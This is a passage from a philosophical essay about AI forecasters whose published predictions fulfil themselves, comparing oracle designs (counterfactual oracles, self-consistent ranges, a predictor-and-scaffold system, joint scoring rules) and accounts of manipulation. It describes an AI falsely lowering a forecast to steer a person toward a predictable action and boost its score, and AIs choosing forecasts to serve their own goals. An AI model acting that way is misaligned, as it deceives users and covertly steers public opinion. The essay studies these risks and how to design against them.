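A good objection is that a forecast might prompt people to think rather than follow it blindly. Someone who hears that 78% of adults will come to think eating animals is wrong may wonder why, read the arguments for the first time and reach a better judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that deliberation can make a group more reliable in this way, even though its members then share more evidence. If reading the arguments raised each person's reliability from 60% to 70%, the share of followers that a large group could tolerate would rise from 17% to 29%. In Macy's second experiment, people who first looked for an explanation were also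 less influenced by earlier answers.

But if people mainly examined reasons, the two forecasts should have similar results, because the arguments about animals are the same whether the AI publishes 22% or 78%. A gap of 56 points suggests that most people responded to the number. They may have read the arguments too, but mainly to find reasons to accept what they already expected to believe. So the reply is weakest where the forecaster has a substantial choice to make, because two very different forecasts would both come true.

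### Where the standards disagree

The bank and the animal question show how much the difficulty of the choice varies:

| Standard | Bank run: 10% or 90% | Animals, everyone reacts: 22% or 78% | Animals, 85% react: 25% or 68% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least interference | 10%, if depositors were calm | 22% | 25% |
| Stability | 10% | Tie | 25% |
| Welfare | 10% | Depends on how much animals count | Depends on how much animals count |
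| Reflective endorsement | 10% | Depends on where deliberation ends | Depends on where deliberation ends |
| Openness | 10%, since failed banks rarely reopen | Tie, judging by opinion alone | 68%, judging by opinion alone |
| Truth | 10%, if the bank is sound | Depends on which view is right | Depends on which view is right |

For a sound bank with calm depositors, every standard leads to the same choice, so the newspaper doesn't need to decide which standard is correct. For the animal question, the welfare and truth standards require an answer to the moral question that prompted the forecast. Reflective endorsement requires a long and expensive process that may not produce a single answer. Least interference, stability and openness don't require taking a side on animals, but they depend on where the baseline and the border are, which the company can only estimate.

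A company can also use a neutral-sounding standard to hide a choice of outcome. If 85% of the public reacts, choosing stability as the standard gives a forecast of 25%, and choosing openness gives 68%. An executive who knew both figures could pick the outcome first and then announce the standard that leads to it. Writing down the standard before anyone calculates the forecasts would make this harder, but it wouldn't settle who has the right to write it.

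## Ways to take the choice away from the forecaster

If the forecaster had no choice to make, nobody would need a standard for choosing between forecasts. Several researchers have designed AI systems to remove the choice, mostly because they worry that an AI able to pick among several self-fulfilling forecasts could learn to do so for goals of its own. Retraining without a goal also avoids a deliberate choice, but the starting point then determines the result. A good test of whether the other designs do better is the worked example about eating animals, where forecasts of 22%, 50% and 78% would each come true and endorsement would be 35% if the AI published nothing.

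### Predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer

An AI could report the no-forecast baseline, which has only one value. Training it to do so is difficult because people normally read its forecasts and react to them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose giving each of the AI's answers a small chance of being hidden from everyone. If an answer is hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. If it isn't hidden, the operators give the AI a score of zero and switch it off before reading the answer.

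The AI's reward is I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if people read it. The AI has no reason to influence readers, because its reward is zero whenever people read the answer. Hidden answers can't influence anyone, so honesty is again the best strategy under the scoring rule. The best answer is what the AI expects to happen if nobody reads it, which is 35% in the worked example.

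This removes both the choice between forecasts and the reward for exaggerating, but it makes the published forecast wrong. After people read 35%, endorsement falls to 28.5%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed too low, because every company earned 30% more than predicted. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network could not learn this because it was trained only on hidden forecasts.

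Heitzig objects that such a forecast assumes nobody reads it, which becomes false as soon as someone does. People who asked what share of adults will endorse the view in 2046 are instead told what the share would be if nobody read the forecast. An honest label ("35%, if you hadn't read this") would help, but readers still wouldn't know what share to expect now that they have read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an AI whose answers people read, but which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. They recommend asking it questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. The animal question fails this test. Without a forecast, most adults won't endorse the view, so "no" is the best answer, but "yes" would be just as accurate if the AI published it. A company could use this test to screen questions, and would then refuse exactly those where the AI has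 a choice.

Even with hidden answers, the designers have to decide which imagined world the AI should describe. Hudson and Treutlein consider several in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. One is a world where this particular AI doesn't exist, but people there would probably build another and ask it the same question. A world where no such AI could exist avoids that problem, but it may be too different from the real one to be useful, and nobody knows how to train an AI to describe it. A third is a world where a simpler forecaster with fixed answers takes the AI's place. Whoever picks this stand-in has a lot of influence over the answer. In the worked example, a stand-in that always said 35% would lead the AI to predict 28.5%, while one that always said 60% would lead it to predict 66%.

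Users can also defeat the lottery, since those who want a hidden answer will rephrase the question or ask another AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second AI after the first one's answer has disappeared. For the 2046 question, that ban would have to last twenty years and cover every competitor.

Several self-fulfilling forecasts can return if each forecaster assumes that nobody will read its own answer but knows that people will read another's. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual forecaster about semiconductor prices. Suppose two such AIs answer the animal question, and that the whole public would listen to one if the other's answer disappeared. Each AI then predicts how the public would react to its rival's figure. The two forecasts are consistent with each other only if both are 22%, both are 50% or both are 78%, which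 are the original three candidates. If each company instead had half the public, and neither half would ever listen to the other company, the only solution would be for both AIs to say about 30%.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so no real answers have to be hidden. This avoids decades of waiting, but the forecast depends on how the AI models people who never get their answer. The paper reports one risk from simulations of a related design, in which the modeled people had no working terminal for changing the AI's goals and ended up physically attacking the AI.

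### Reporting a range

Heitzig still requires a forecast to be accurate after publication, but lets the AI publish a set of values instead of one, so that it needn't choose among 22%, 50% and 78%. Heitzig aims to find a set that the mathematics determines completely.

Let f(C) be the outcome when the AI publishes the set C. For a set with one value, f is the ordinary response function, so f({p}) = g(p). Publishing the empty set means publishing no forecast, so f(∅) is the baseline of 35%.

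It isn't enough to require that the outcome falls somewhere in the set. "Between 0% and 100%" would always pass, and so would many narrower ranges, which would leave the AI with even more to choose from. Heitzig therefore requires *strong self-consistency*. The set must contain every outcome that could follow from publishing the set or any part of it, including the empty part, and it must contain nothing else:

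C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

One advantage is that the outcome still falls within the full set if a newspaper quotes only part of the set. The set also always includes the baseline, because quoting none of it counts as quoting a part.

The right-hand side of the formula is an operator that turns one set into another. Enlarging the input set keeps all its parts and adds more, so it never removes anything from the output, however erratically people react. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski shows that such an operator leaves at least one set unchanged, and that one of the unchanged sets lies inside all the others. Heitzig's AI reports this smallest set, called the operator's *least fixed point*. If nobody reacts to forecasts, the set contains only the baseline.

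The AI can find the set by starting with nothing and applying the operator repeatedly. In the worked example, the first step gives 35%, and the second adds 28.5%, the outcome of publishing 35%. Further steps add the outcomes of publishing those values separately or together. The result may have gaps, and a set with gaps is awkward to publish, so Heitzig also works out a version that allows only intervals. It gives a simple answer under three conditions:

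- The response function g is continuous.
- A higher forecast never lowers the outcome.
- Publishing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce.

The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast reached by repeatedly revising the baseline. In the example, the upper end stays at 35% because the interval has to include the baseline. The lower end follows the same revisions as before and stops at 22%.

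The AI would therefore publish "22% to 35%". This forecast is accurate, because the third condition guarantees an outcome between 22% and 28.5%. But the upper half of the range is there only to include the baseline, and a reader might plan for 33%, which can't happen once people have heard the forecast.

The range also omits 78%. Heitzig defends this by noting, correctly, that someone who started from the baseline and kept revising would never get there. But the omission makes the published range depend heavily on which side of the border the baseline falls. The AI would publish "22% to 49%" if the baseline were 49%, but "51% to 78%" if it were 51%. If people react to the middle of a range, endorsement would end up at about 29% in the first case and 71% in the second.

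An even-handed variant avoids this by reporting the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling single value. In the example, that set is "22% to 78%". But this answer is nearly useless for planning, since endorsement would be between 20% and 80% whatever the AI published.

Heitzig's own example is about a startup founder who consults an AI. Single forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would come true, with 80% as the unstable border, and the baseline is 40%. Vague answers unsettle the founder and pull the outcome back towards 40%. If the published set has midpoint m and width w, the outcome is

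f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

The smallest set covers 10% to about 26%, plus separate values such as 31% and 40%. It includes neither 80% nor 90%. The gaps appear because the founder's dislike of vagueness violates the third condition, and more of them appear as the calculation gets more precise. The even-handed answer is "10% to 90%", and a founder who hears it ends up at 41%.

Heitzig considers and rejects a third option, extending the range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast. If the startup's baseline were 60%, the nearest stable forecast would be 90%, so the range would be 60% to 90%. But publishing 60% alone would produce about 54%, which is outside that range, and further revisions would lower the forecast to 10%.

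Both of the remaining variants follow a fixed rule that leaves the AI no discretion. The designers still have to choose between them, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision, and he leaves open which is better. Their choice could greatly affect endorsement. If the public reacts to the middle of a range, "22% to 35%" leads to endorsement of about 24%, and "22% to 78%" leads to 50%. If the press reports only that support "could reach 78%", and people react to that figure alone, endorsement will reach 78%. The published range would be accurate in all these cases, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal that an editor's choice had determined the outcome.

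The calculation also grows quickly when questions are connected. Heitzig shows how to approximate the answer with shapes whose sides face a fixed list of directions. For three connected questions, the method guarantees an error below one percentage point if the list has about 5.8 billion directions. A shorter list might be accurate enough in practice, but an AI that forecasts thousands of related opinions would need a method that takes less computation.

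### Criteria written in advance

Researchers at LawZero accept that something has to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, and they try to keep that choice out of the part of the system that learns. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the system in two. The *predictor* estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards or penalises it for the effects of its published answers. The *scaffold* is human-readable code that puts questions to the predictor and decides which answers to release.

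*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical project overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes a predictor that learns to answer how likely an event would be if the predictor gave the forecast q, even though it might actually give another. The developers repeat the question for different values of q. Each question has a single correct answer, even when several forecasts would come true. Together the answers trace out the response function without requiring the predictor to choose among those forecasts.

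The scaffold then looks for an answer that satisfies a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the event and x is the background information. The "do" means that the scaffold sets the answer from outside, so the predictor treats it as a cause of later events and not as evidence about earlier ones. The constraint is g(p) = p in different notation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that several values may satisfy it, or none. If none does, the scaffold can release the value that comes closest to satisfying it. If several do, it has to choose by explicit criteria that auditors can check.

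They list acceptable criteria including calibration on fixed data, how closely an answer satisfies the constraint, results on fixed tests, and a lower predicted probability of some specified harm. Of these, only the harm criterion might break the tie in the animal example. The forecasts of 22%, 50% and 78% all satisfy the constraint exactly, and the predictor's calibration on old data is the same whichever one the scaffold releases.

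Harm works well as a criterion for the newspaper that forecasts bank runs, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true. The scaffold also has a safeguard that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm too far above what they would be if nothing were released. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) Suppose a run has a 5% chance if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 10% raises the log-odds by about 0.75, and printing 90% raises them by about 5.1, so a threshold of 1 would allow the 10% forecast and block the 90% one. The safeguard depends on silence being the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where silence carries risks too.

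For the animal question, the scaffold would favour 78% if the designers defined the harm as animal suffering, and 22% if they defined it as farmers losing their livelihoods. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to people and call it a very difficult normative question. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Moving the choice from the AI's training into a document that people can read and dispute is an improvement, but whoever writes the document still has to make that choice.

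Fornasiere and colleagues suggest breaking ties by picking the forecast that commits the least about the future, regardless of consequences. If this means the one closest to even odds, the newspaper would print 60%, the unstable forecast, which would make a run six times as likely as the 10% forecast would. Heitzig's smallest set is another candidate that needs no definition of harm, but it usually contains many answers and the scaffold releases only one.

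The predictor might still favour one future without anyone noticing, so Bengio and colleagues want its training to treat futures alike when they differ only by a symmetry that the evidence can't distinguish. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor with a preference could push the number towards a target. A predictor that treated up and down alike couldn't push it towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. It could still push towards zero, which is its own mirror image. A country where 22% oppose eating animals isn't a mirror image of one where 78% do, so this protection may not help much with forecasts of that opinion.

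The design also depends on estimates for answers that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues describe getting these estimates right as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues propose setting up small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A forecast of a country's moral opinion over twenty years would be a large extrapolation from those situations.

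### Making forecasters compete

Another approach is to change the score so that a forecaster gains nothing by steering people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) applies this to a person who asks an AI what would happen after each action they could take. Suppose the first action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second has a 25% chance. If the AI reports this honestly, the person picks the first, and the AI's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely gives the first action only a 20% chance, the person picks the second. The second action's outcome is easier to predict, so the AI's expected score rises to −0.56, and nobody discovers the lie because the person never tries the first action.

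Hudson solves this with at least two forecasters, each scored on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Steering the person towards a predictable action raises everyone's accuracy equally, so it doesn't improve anyone's score. Being more accurate than a rival about the chosen action still does. The person judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. A forecaster can't hide a good action by giving it a pessimistic forecast if a rival is honest about it, and one that oversells a bad action loses points to an honest rival when the person takes it. In every equilibrium, the person takes the best action and all the forecasts about that action are honest. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores of this kind can achieve this result.

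In one example, a hospital's intensive care unit gives extra care only to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, so no single forecast can come true. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which means these patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die. If two competing forecasters instead reported the risk for each option, they would report 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and the hospital would treat the patients.

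In toy experiments, joint scoring improved both the forecasts and the decisions, and it removed manipulation that a model had already learned. But the theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one has no information and always gives even odds, its logarithmic score on a yes-or-no question never changes, and a better-informed rival can again gain by steering the outcome. Two copies of one model would have the same information, but this only helps if each treats the other's answer as fixed. If a copy instead assumes that the other will match its answer, every answer has an expected score of zero, so the scoring gives it no incentive for honesty.

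The theorem doesn't directly apply to the animal question, because it assumes that all the forecast's effects come through one decision, and the public responds to a national forecast through millions of separate decisions. The company could instead treat publication as the decision and ask the competing forecasters what would happen if it published 22%, 78% or nothing. Under joint scoring, they would honestly answer 22%, 78% and 35%. The company would then choose the outcome it preferred, so the power to steer public opinion would pass from the forecasters to the company.

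Hudson has also analysed single forecasts without a decision, in results that the published paper leaves out. One forecaster publishes a figure, and the others see it before giving theirs. If any forecast is self-fulfilling, they all settle on the same self-fulfilling forecast, and none of them prefers it to any other. This removes the incentive that ordinary scoring rules create to make extreme forecasts, so the bank's forecasters would be as content with 60% as with 10% or 90%. But it does not break the original tie, and Hudson warns that the forecast they settle on could still be disastrous.

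### Publishing the whole list

A company could also publish all the self-fulfilling forecasts and let the public decide. For the animal question, it might announce that forecasts of 22%, 50% and 78% would each have come true, and that endorsement would have been 35% if it had published no forecast. The predictor's answers about hypothetical releases are enough to make this list, and the company would no longer be hiding that it had a choice.

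But readers can't tell from the list what will happen. Each figure is what endorsement would have been if the company had published that figure alone, and it published the whole list instead. If 60% of the public took 78% as the forecast and the rest took 22%, endorsement would be nearly 56%, which isn't on the list. The outcome could therefore depend largely on the order of the figures and the headlines about them.

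A vote would settle which forecast to publish, but the result would mostly reflect what people already thought. With a baseline of 35%, the low forecast would probably win, and the vote would be another public signal that the view was unpopular. Even if the high forecast won, people couldn't come to believe that eating animals is wrong just because a majority had voted to publish it.

Most promisingly, the list might weaken the feedback. Someone who learns that a forecast of 22% would have come true just as easily as one of 78% has little reason to treat either figure as evidence about animals. If a little over a fifth of the public stopped reacting as a result, the high forecast would no longer come true, and the only self-fulfilling forecast left would be about 25%. The list would then be out of date, but only because people were following the forecaster less closely. People who conform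 to avoid standing out might still react, because they care what others will think, not why. Nobody seems to have tested which response is more common.

Lists also get long, since ten unrelated questions with two stable forecasts each have 1,024 combinations. Farina and Perdomo note that when predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute. A company that published every forecast it had found could still have missed some, and the public couldn't tell.

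### What each design would lead to

The designs differ in what the public hears and what happens next. The figures for ranges assume that people react to the middle of the range.

| Design | What the public hears | Endorsement that follows | Where a choice remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual forecast | 35% | 28.5% | Which imagined world the AI describes |
| Smallest interval | 22% to 35% | 24% | Which set rule the designers adopt, and which end the press reports |
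| Even-handed interval | 22% to 78% | 50% | The same |
| Predictor and scaffold | 22%, 50% or 78% | The published figure | The criteria, above all the definition of harm |
| Joint scoring of a single forecast | 22%, 50% or 78% | The published figure | Whatever leads the competitors to one figure |
| Joint scoring of the publication decision | The figure the company prefers, or nothing | The published figure, or 35% | The company's preferences |
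| Full list | 22%, 50% and 78% | Anywhere from 22% to 78% | The order, the headlines and the public's reaction |

The first three designs give the AI no discretion and don't mention animals, yet endorsement ranges from 24% to 50% across them. It would be 35% if the AI stayed silent. A company that can calculate these figures before adopting a design can choose the outcome by choosing the design.

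## When selection is legitimate and when it is manipulation

Suppose the company works out that forecasts of 22% and 78% would each come true if published. It wants people to turn against livestock farming, so it publishes 78% and doesn't mention 22%. Twenty years later the survey finds 78%. The company has told no lie, and nobody could have made a more accurate forecast. But people who later learned how it had chosen the figure might well feel manipulated. Whether they would be right depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

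### Four accounts of manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising clearly fits this definition, unlike a sign warning drivers about deer. He finds it hard to accuse an institution of manipulation if it only gives people facts, which seems to clear the company. But he makes an exception for facts that fix attention on one aspect of a situation, such as a label on genetically modified food that alarms shoppers for no good reason. A forecast of 78% similarly draws attention to how many people will hold a view and away from whether the view is right.

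On this account, whether the company has manipulated people depends on why they respond to the forecast. Someone who adopts the view because they dislike being in a minority has hardly reflected at all. Someone who takes the forecast as a sign that the arguments for the view are good has reflected, so they have less to complain about under Sunstein's definition. Yet the company has misled them more seriously, because they took the figure as evidence about animals when it mostly reflected the company's wishes.

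Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, deal with this case better. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally steering people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, without their being aware of it or easily able to discover it. The forecast is public, but nobody outside the company can see that a forecast of 22% would also have come true. To discover this, a user would have to estimate how the whole country would have reacted to a figure that nobody published. They also list telling people what others have decided as one way to exploit the tendency to conform.

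The usual objection is that some manipulation happens in plain sight. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she can see exactly what he is doing. A company that announced it had chosen 78% because most people can't bear to be in a minority would also be exploiting a weakness, even though it hid nothing.

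Robert Noggle gives a broader account of trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), he argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant standards, such as truth for beliefs. He takes these standards to be the manipulator's own. The company is therefore tricking people if it counts on them believing that 78% was coming anyway and knows this is false. If it sincerely believed this too, it would not be tricking them, however careless it had been.

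In 2025, Noggle extended the account to include pressure, arguing that people who give in against their better judgment are also making a mistake. That would cover someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but pretends otherwise at work because they expect to be outnumbered.

Michael Klenk thinks all of this puts too much weight on what manipulators are trying to do to their victims. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he focuses instead on whether someone chose their method of influence because it would reveal reasons to the other person. He imagines a politician who doesn't care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because those arguments win votes. Klenk counts this as manipulation, even though the voters end up with a reasonable belief and good grounds for it.

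Klenk's account seems harsh on the politician, whose voters can check the arguments. It is more convincing for the forecaster, because a bare percentage gives people no argument to check. On this account, the company manipulates the public even if the view about animals is correct and the company knows it.

The accounts disagree more sharply when nobody intended the effect. Suppose the AI publishes 78% because of a starting figure left over from its training text. Nobody tried to influence anyone, so the definitions of Sunstein, Noggle, and Susser and colleagues don't apply. The essay *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* offers a wider category, non-accidental influence, which can include what a system does because of the goal it was optimised for. The leftover starting figure would still be an accident, but a figure selected because the scoring rule favours extreme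 forecasts would be non-accidental, even if nobody at the company had noticed the rule's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option, which is to trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

### How an accurate forecast can mislead

True statements can mislead through what listeners reasonably take them to imply, so the company's best defence, that its forecast was true, may not be enough. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, show how this happens when officials use predictions to decide who gets help. "This worker is at high risk of long-term unemployment" can mean that the worker will stay unemployed whatever anyone does, or that they will stay unemployed unless someone steps in. A statistical model usually supports neither reading, because it estimates what will happen if the employment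 office carries on as usual. A caseworker who hears that the case is hopeless may give the training place to someone else, and the worker then stays unemployed, as predicted.

A forecast that 78% of adults will come to think eating animals is wrong is ambiguous in the same way. Most people would take it to mean that opinion will reach 78% whatever the AI publishes, but the company knows only that this will happen if the AI publishes 78%. The company could prevent the misunderstanding by adding "but it would have been 22% if we had published 22%", without retracting any of the original forecast.

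A speaker can manipulate people by leaving out a true statement. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob that her view on abortion is right. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development because she thinks Bob would wrongly count them against her view. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he would want to judge for himself whether those facts matter.

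Breakey excuses omissions that people have good reason to expect. Judges tell jurors that they won't hear certain kinds of evidence, and customers know that a salesman won't list a product's faults. He also excuses speakers who run out of time. Neither exception covers the company, because people consult a forecaster expecting a neutral answer, and the missing information fits in one sentence. If a campaign group published the forecast under its own name, readers would be more wary, and fewer of them would follow it.

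### The publicity test

Breakey says that Anna's method fails a "sunlight test" because it only works if Bob doesn't know about it. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for politics in 1795, arguing that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle is incompatible with being made public. An AI forecaster can be tested numerically, by checking whether its forecast would still come true if it added that other forecasts would have come true as well and explained why it chose this one.

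Suppose this disclosure leads 30% of the public to stop reacting to the forecast, so endorsement in this group stays at the baseline of 35%, while the other 70% respond as before. If the AI publishes 78% with the disclosure, endorsement reaches only 65%. No other high forecast comes true either, and the only self-fulfilling forecast left is about 27%. The 78% consensus was therefore possible only because the company's choice of forecasts was concealed from the public.

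The 70% is an assumption, and a different figure could change the result of the test. A high forecast would survive full disclosure if more than about 80% of the public still reacted. A company could roughly estimate whether its forecast would survive by showing some people the forecast alone and others the forecast with the explanation.

A forecast passes the test more easily if it is on the same side as the baseline. If a company published 22% to protect the meat industry and then disclosed its motive, the outcome would be about 26%, only 4 points from its forecast. Its motive would be as partisan as that of a company that published 78%. The test measures how much an outcome depends on secrecy, and a biased forecaster may need little secrecy if opinion already leans its way.

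A selection can also be objectionable even if it passes the test, as the father's open guilt trip was. People who conform out of fear of disapproval may keep conforming after they learn how the company chose the figure, because they still expect their neighbours to follow it.

A choice that fails the test may still be justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong, and many would let an interrogator manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A newspaper might be justified in hiding the fact that a forecast of a bank run would also have come true, if that were the only way to save thousands of people's deposits. But it probably wouldn't have to hide anything, because it could print that a run is unlikely, that predicting one might have caused it, and that the bank is sound. Depositors who read this would have a good reason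 to leave their money in the bank, and they would know that other readers had the same reason.

### Whether unavoidable influence excuses the forecaster

The company could reply that it had to publish something. Any figure would have influenced people, and so would sudden silence from a forecaster they had come to rely on. If influence is unavoidable, it may seem unfair to call one choice manipulation and another innocent.

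Defenders of nudging make the same argument. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people without forcing them. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to agree to it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Even a surgeon who gives both figures has to give one first. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Since neither the surgeon nor the manager can avoid influencing people, defenders say, they may as well do it deliberately and for a good purpose.

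The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into other passengers. He notices a rival for the job standing by the doors and bumps him out onto the platform just as the doors close. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for deliberately bumping his rival off the train.

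The reply succeeds against a company that picked 78% to serve a cause. That doesn't mean a forecaster should ignore the effects of its choice. If the train lurches and Jones has to fall against somebody, he can decently try to avoid the woman with a broken arm. He is still aiming his fall, but for a reason the other passengers would accept. A newspaper that picks the calm forecast for a sound bank has a similar reason. The company has no such reason on the animal question, because the public disagrees about which outcome is harmful.

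A company that has to publish a forecast can still choose how much it influences opinion. The high forecast moves opinion more than three times as far from the baseline as the low one, so a company that chose the high one can't excuse all of its effect by saying that the smaller effect was inevitable. Having to publish a figure also didn't prevent the company from explaining its choice.

### Conventions and questions with better answers

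Choosing what a whole population will do is sometimes plainly legitimate. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed situations in which people want to act alike and there is more than one acceptable way to do so. Drivers, for example, want to use the same side of the road as everyone else. Either side would work, but somebody has to choose one.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. This explains why an authority may choose which side of the road people drive on. Drivers already have a reason to match each other, and they can't do so if each decides independently which side is best.

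In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament later decided to switch, largely because Sweden's neighbours drove on the right, and the whole country changed sides one Sunday in September 1967. The official announcement that everybody would soon be driving on the right came true because people believed it. It also easily passed the publicity test, because every driver knew it would have worked just as well if everyone had stayed on the left, and knowing this gave nobody a reason to stay there.

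Most moral opinions don't meet Lewis's conditions. Someone who thinks that eating animals is wrong doesn't think so in order to match other people, and wouldn't willingly switch to the opposite view just because others held it. If the question has a better and a worse answer, 22% and 78% aren't equally good in the way that driving on the left and driving on the right are. The same is true of many philosophical questions, such as whether a huge, barely happy population is better than a small, very happy one. People don't need to agree on the answer in the way that drivers need to agree on a side of the road.

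The company would need a stronger justification if, as a simple form of moral relativism holds, what is wrong in a society depends on what its members accept. Publishing 78% would then help make eating animals wrong, so the company would be choosing what is right as well as what people believe.

Some moral and philosophical questions are partly matters of convention. Societies differ over how long to mourn and how much to tip, and it often matters more that people know what to expect than which custom they follow. Philosophers may also benefit from agreeing on what a technical term means. A forecaster that helped people settle on one custom or definition would be doing something like what Sweden's parliament did. But many questions also have a part that isn't conventional. For example, convention may determine how people show respect for the dead, but it doesn't determine whether they should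 respect them.

Societies also need common rules on matters where people think some answers are better than others. A parliament may have to decide which methods of slaughter to allow before the public agrees about animals. But a law settles what people must do and leaves them free to think it mistaken. A company that chooses a forecast of moral opinion influences what people think. Raz later added that authority is not legitimate where it matters more for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Moral convictions probably belong in that category, even if the AI is wiser than the people it advises.

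### Who may decide

Consent would answer much of the complaint. Sunstein notes that a smoker who desperately wants to quit may benefit from manipulation, and such a person might well ask for it. Users could agree in advance to a rule for choosing among accurate forecasts, just as patients in clinical trials often agree not to know which treatment they are getting. These users would then be much like Breakey's jurors, who know that the court withholds some things from them but not what they are.

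A public forecast affects people who never agreed to its influence. A livestock farmer may never have used the AI, yet he loses his customers if 78% of adults turn against his work. Even if his customers consent to having their own opinions influenced, they can't consent on his behalf.

A public mandate to select forecasts could cover people who never read them, as central banks' legal mandates cover people who never read an inflation forecast. An elected parliament could plausibly tell forecasters to choose a forecast of calm over one of panic when a sound bank is at risk. A mandate to choose moral opinions is much more dangerous, because a government that controlled the forecast could help produce the majority that re-elects it. Governments do try to change moral attitudes, for instance with campaigns against drink-driving, but everyone can see that these campaigns are meant to persuade,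 and opponents can answer their arguments. It would be safer for a parliament to set a general selection rule before anyone knew which forecasts the rule would favour.

People also need a way to contest the choice, which is unusually hard when the forecast is self-fulfilling. Zezulka and Genin point out that the makers of a self-defeating forecast can at least see that something has gone wrong. A self-fulfilling forecast looks like a success, and people may conclude that things couldn't have turned out otherwise. Critics would need a record of the forecasts that the company considered and rejected.

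They would also need it early, because a settled consensus is hard to reverse. But the company can't invite objections from everyone before publishing a forecast, since showing it to everyone would publish it. A small independent panel could review it in private, but the public would then have to trust the panel instead.

Each of these safeguards matters more when one forecaster has most of the influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*, the largest average change a firm could cause in the people it deals with by changing its own actions. In the worked example, switching the forecast from 22% to 78% would change the opinions of at least 56% of adults. In a simple model of competition they review, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. That result may be too optimistic for forecasters whose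 systems learn from the same surveys and so move opinion together.

The same model implies that a firm gains performative power when it can personalise its predictions. This is a particular worry with chatbots, which could tell a nurse what most nurses will think about eating animals and a student what most students will think. Each forecast might be accurate, and no single user would see the overall pattern.

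### Prediction as power

The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes a broader version of this complaint in her book *Prophecy* (2026). *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review in The Philosopher, quotes what she calls the book's main lesson, that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". She thinks even sincere predictions can be power moves, because they create political currents that change the world. She also argues that predictions can be estimates, wishes or warnings but never facts, because there are no facts about the future. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* adds that she thinks algorithmic forecasts can obscure who is accountable for what happens.

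Véliz's description goes too far as a claim about predictions in general. The reviewer, Martin Cohen, objects that some statements about the future seem factual, such as that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. A forecast of rain is also not usually a bid for power. But the description fits the opening case unusually well. Before the AI publishes anything, public opinion in 2046 depends on a decision that the AI's owners can make, and presenting the forecast as a discovery hides that decision.

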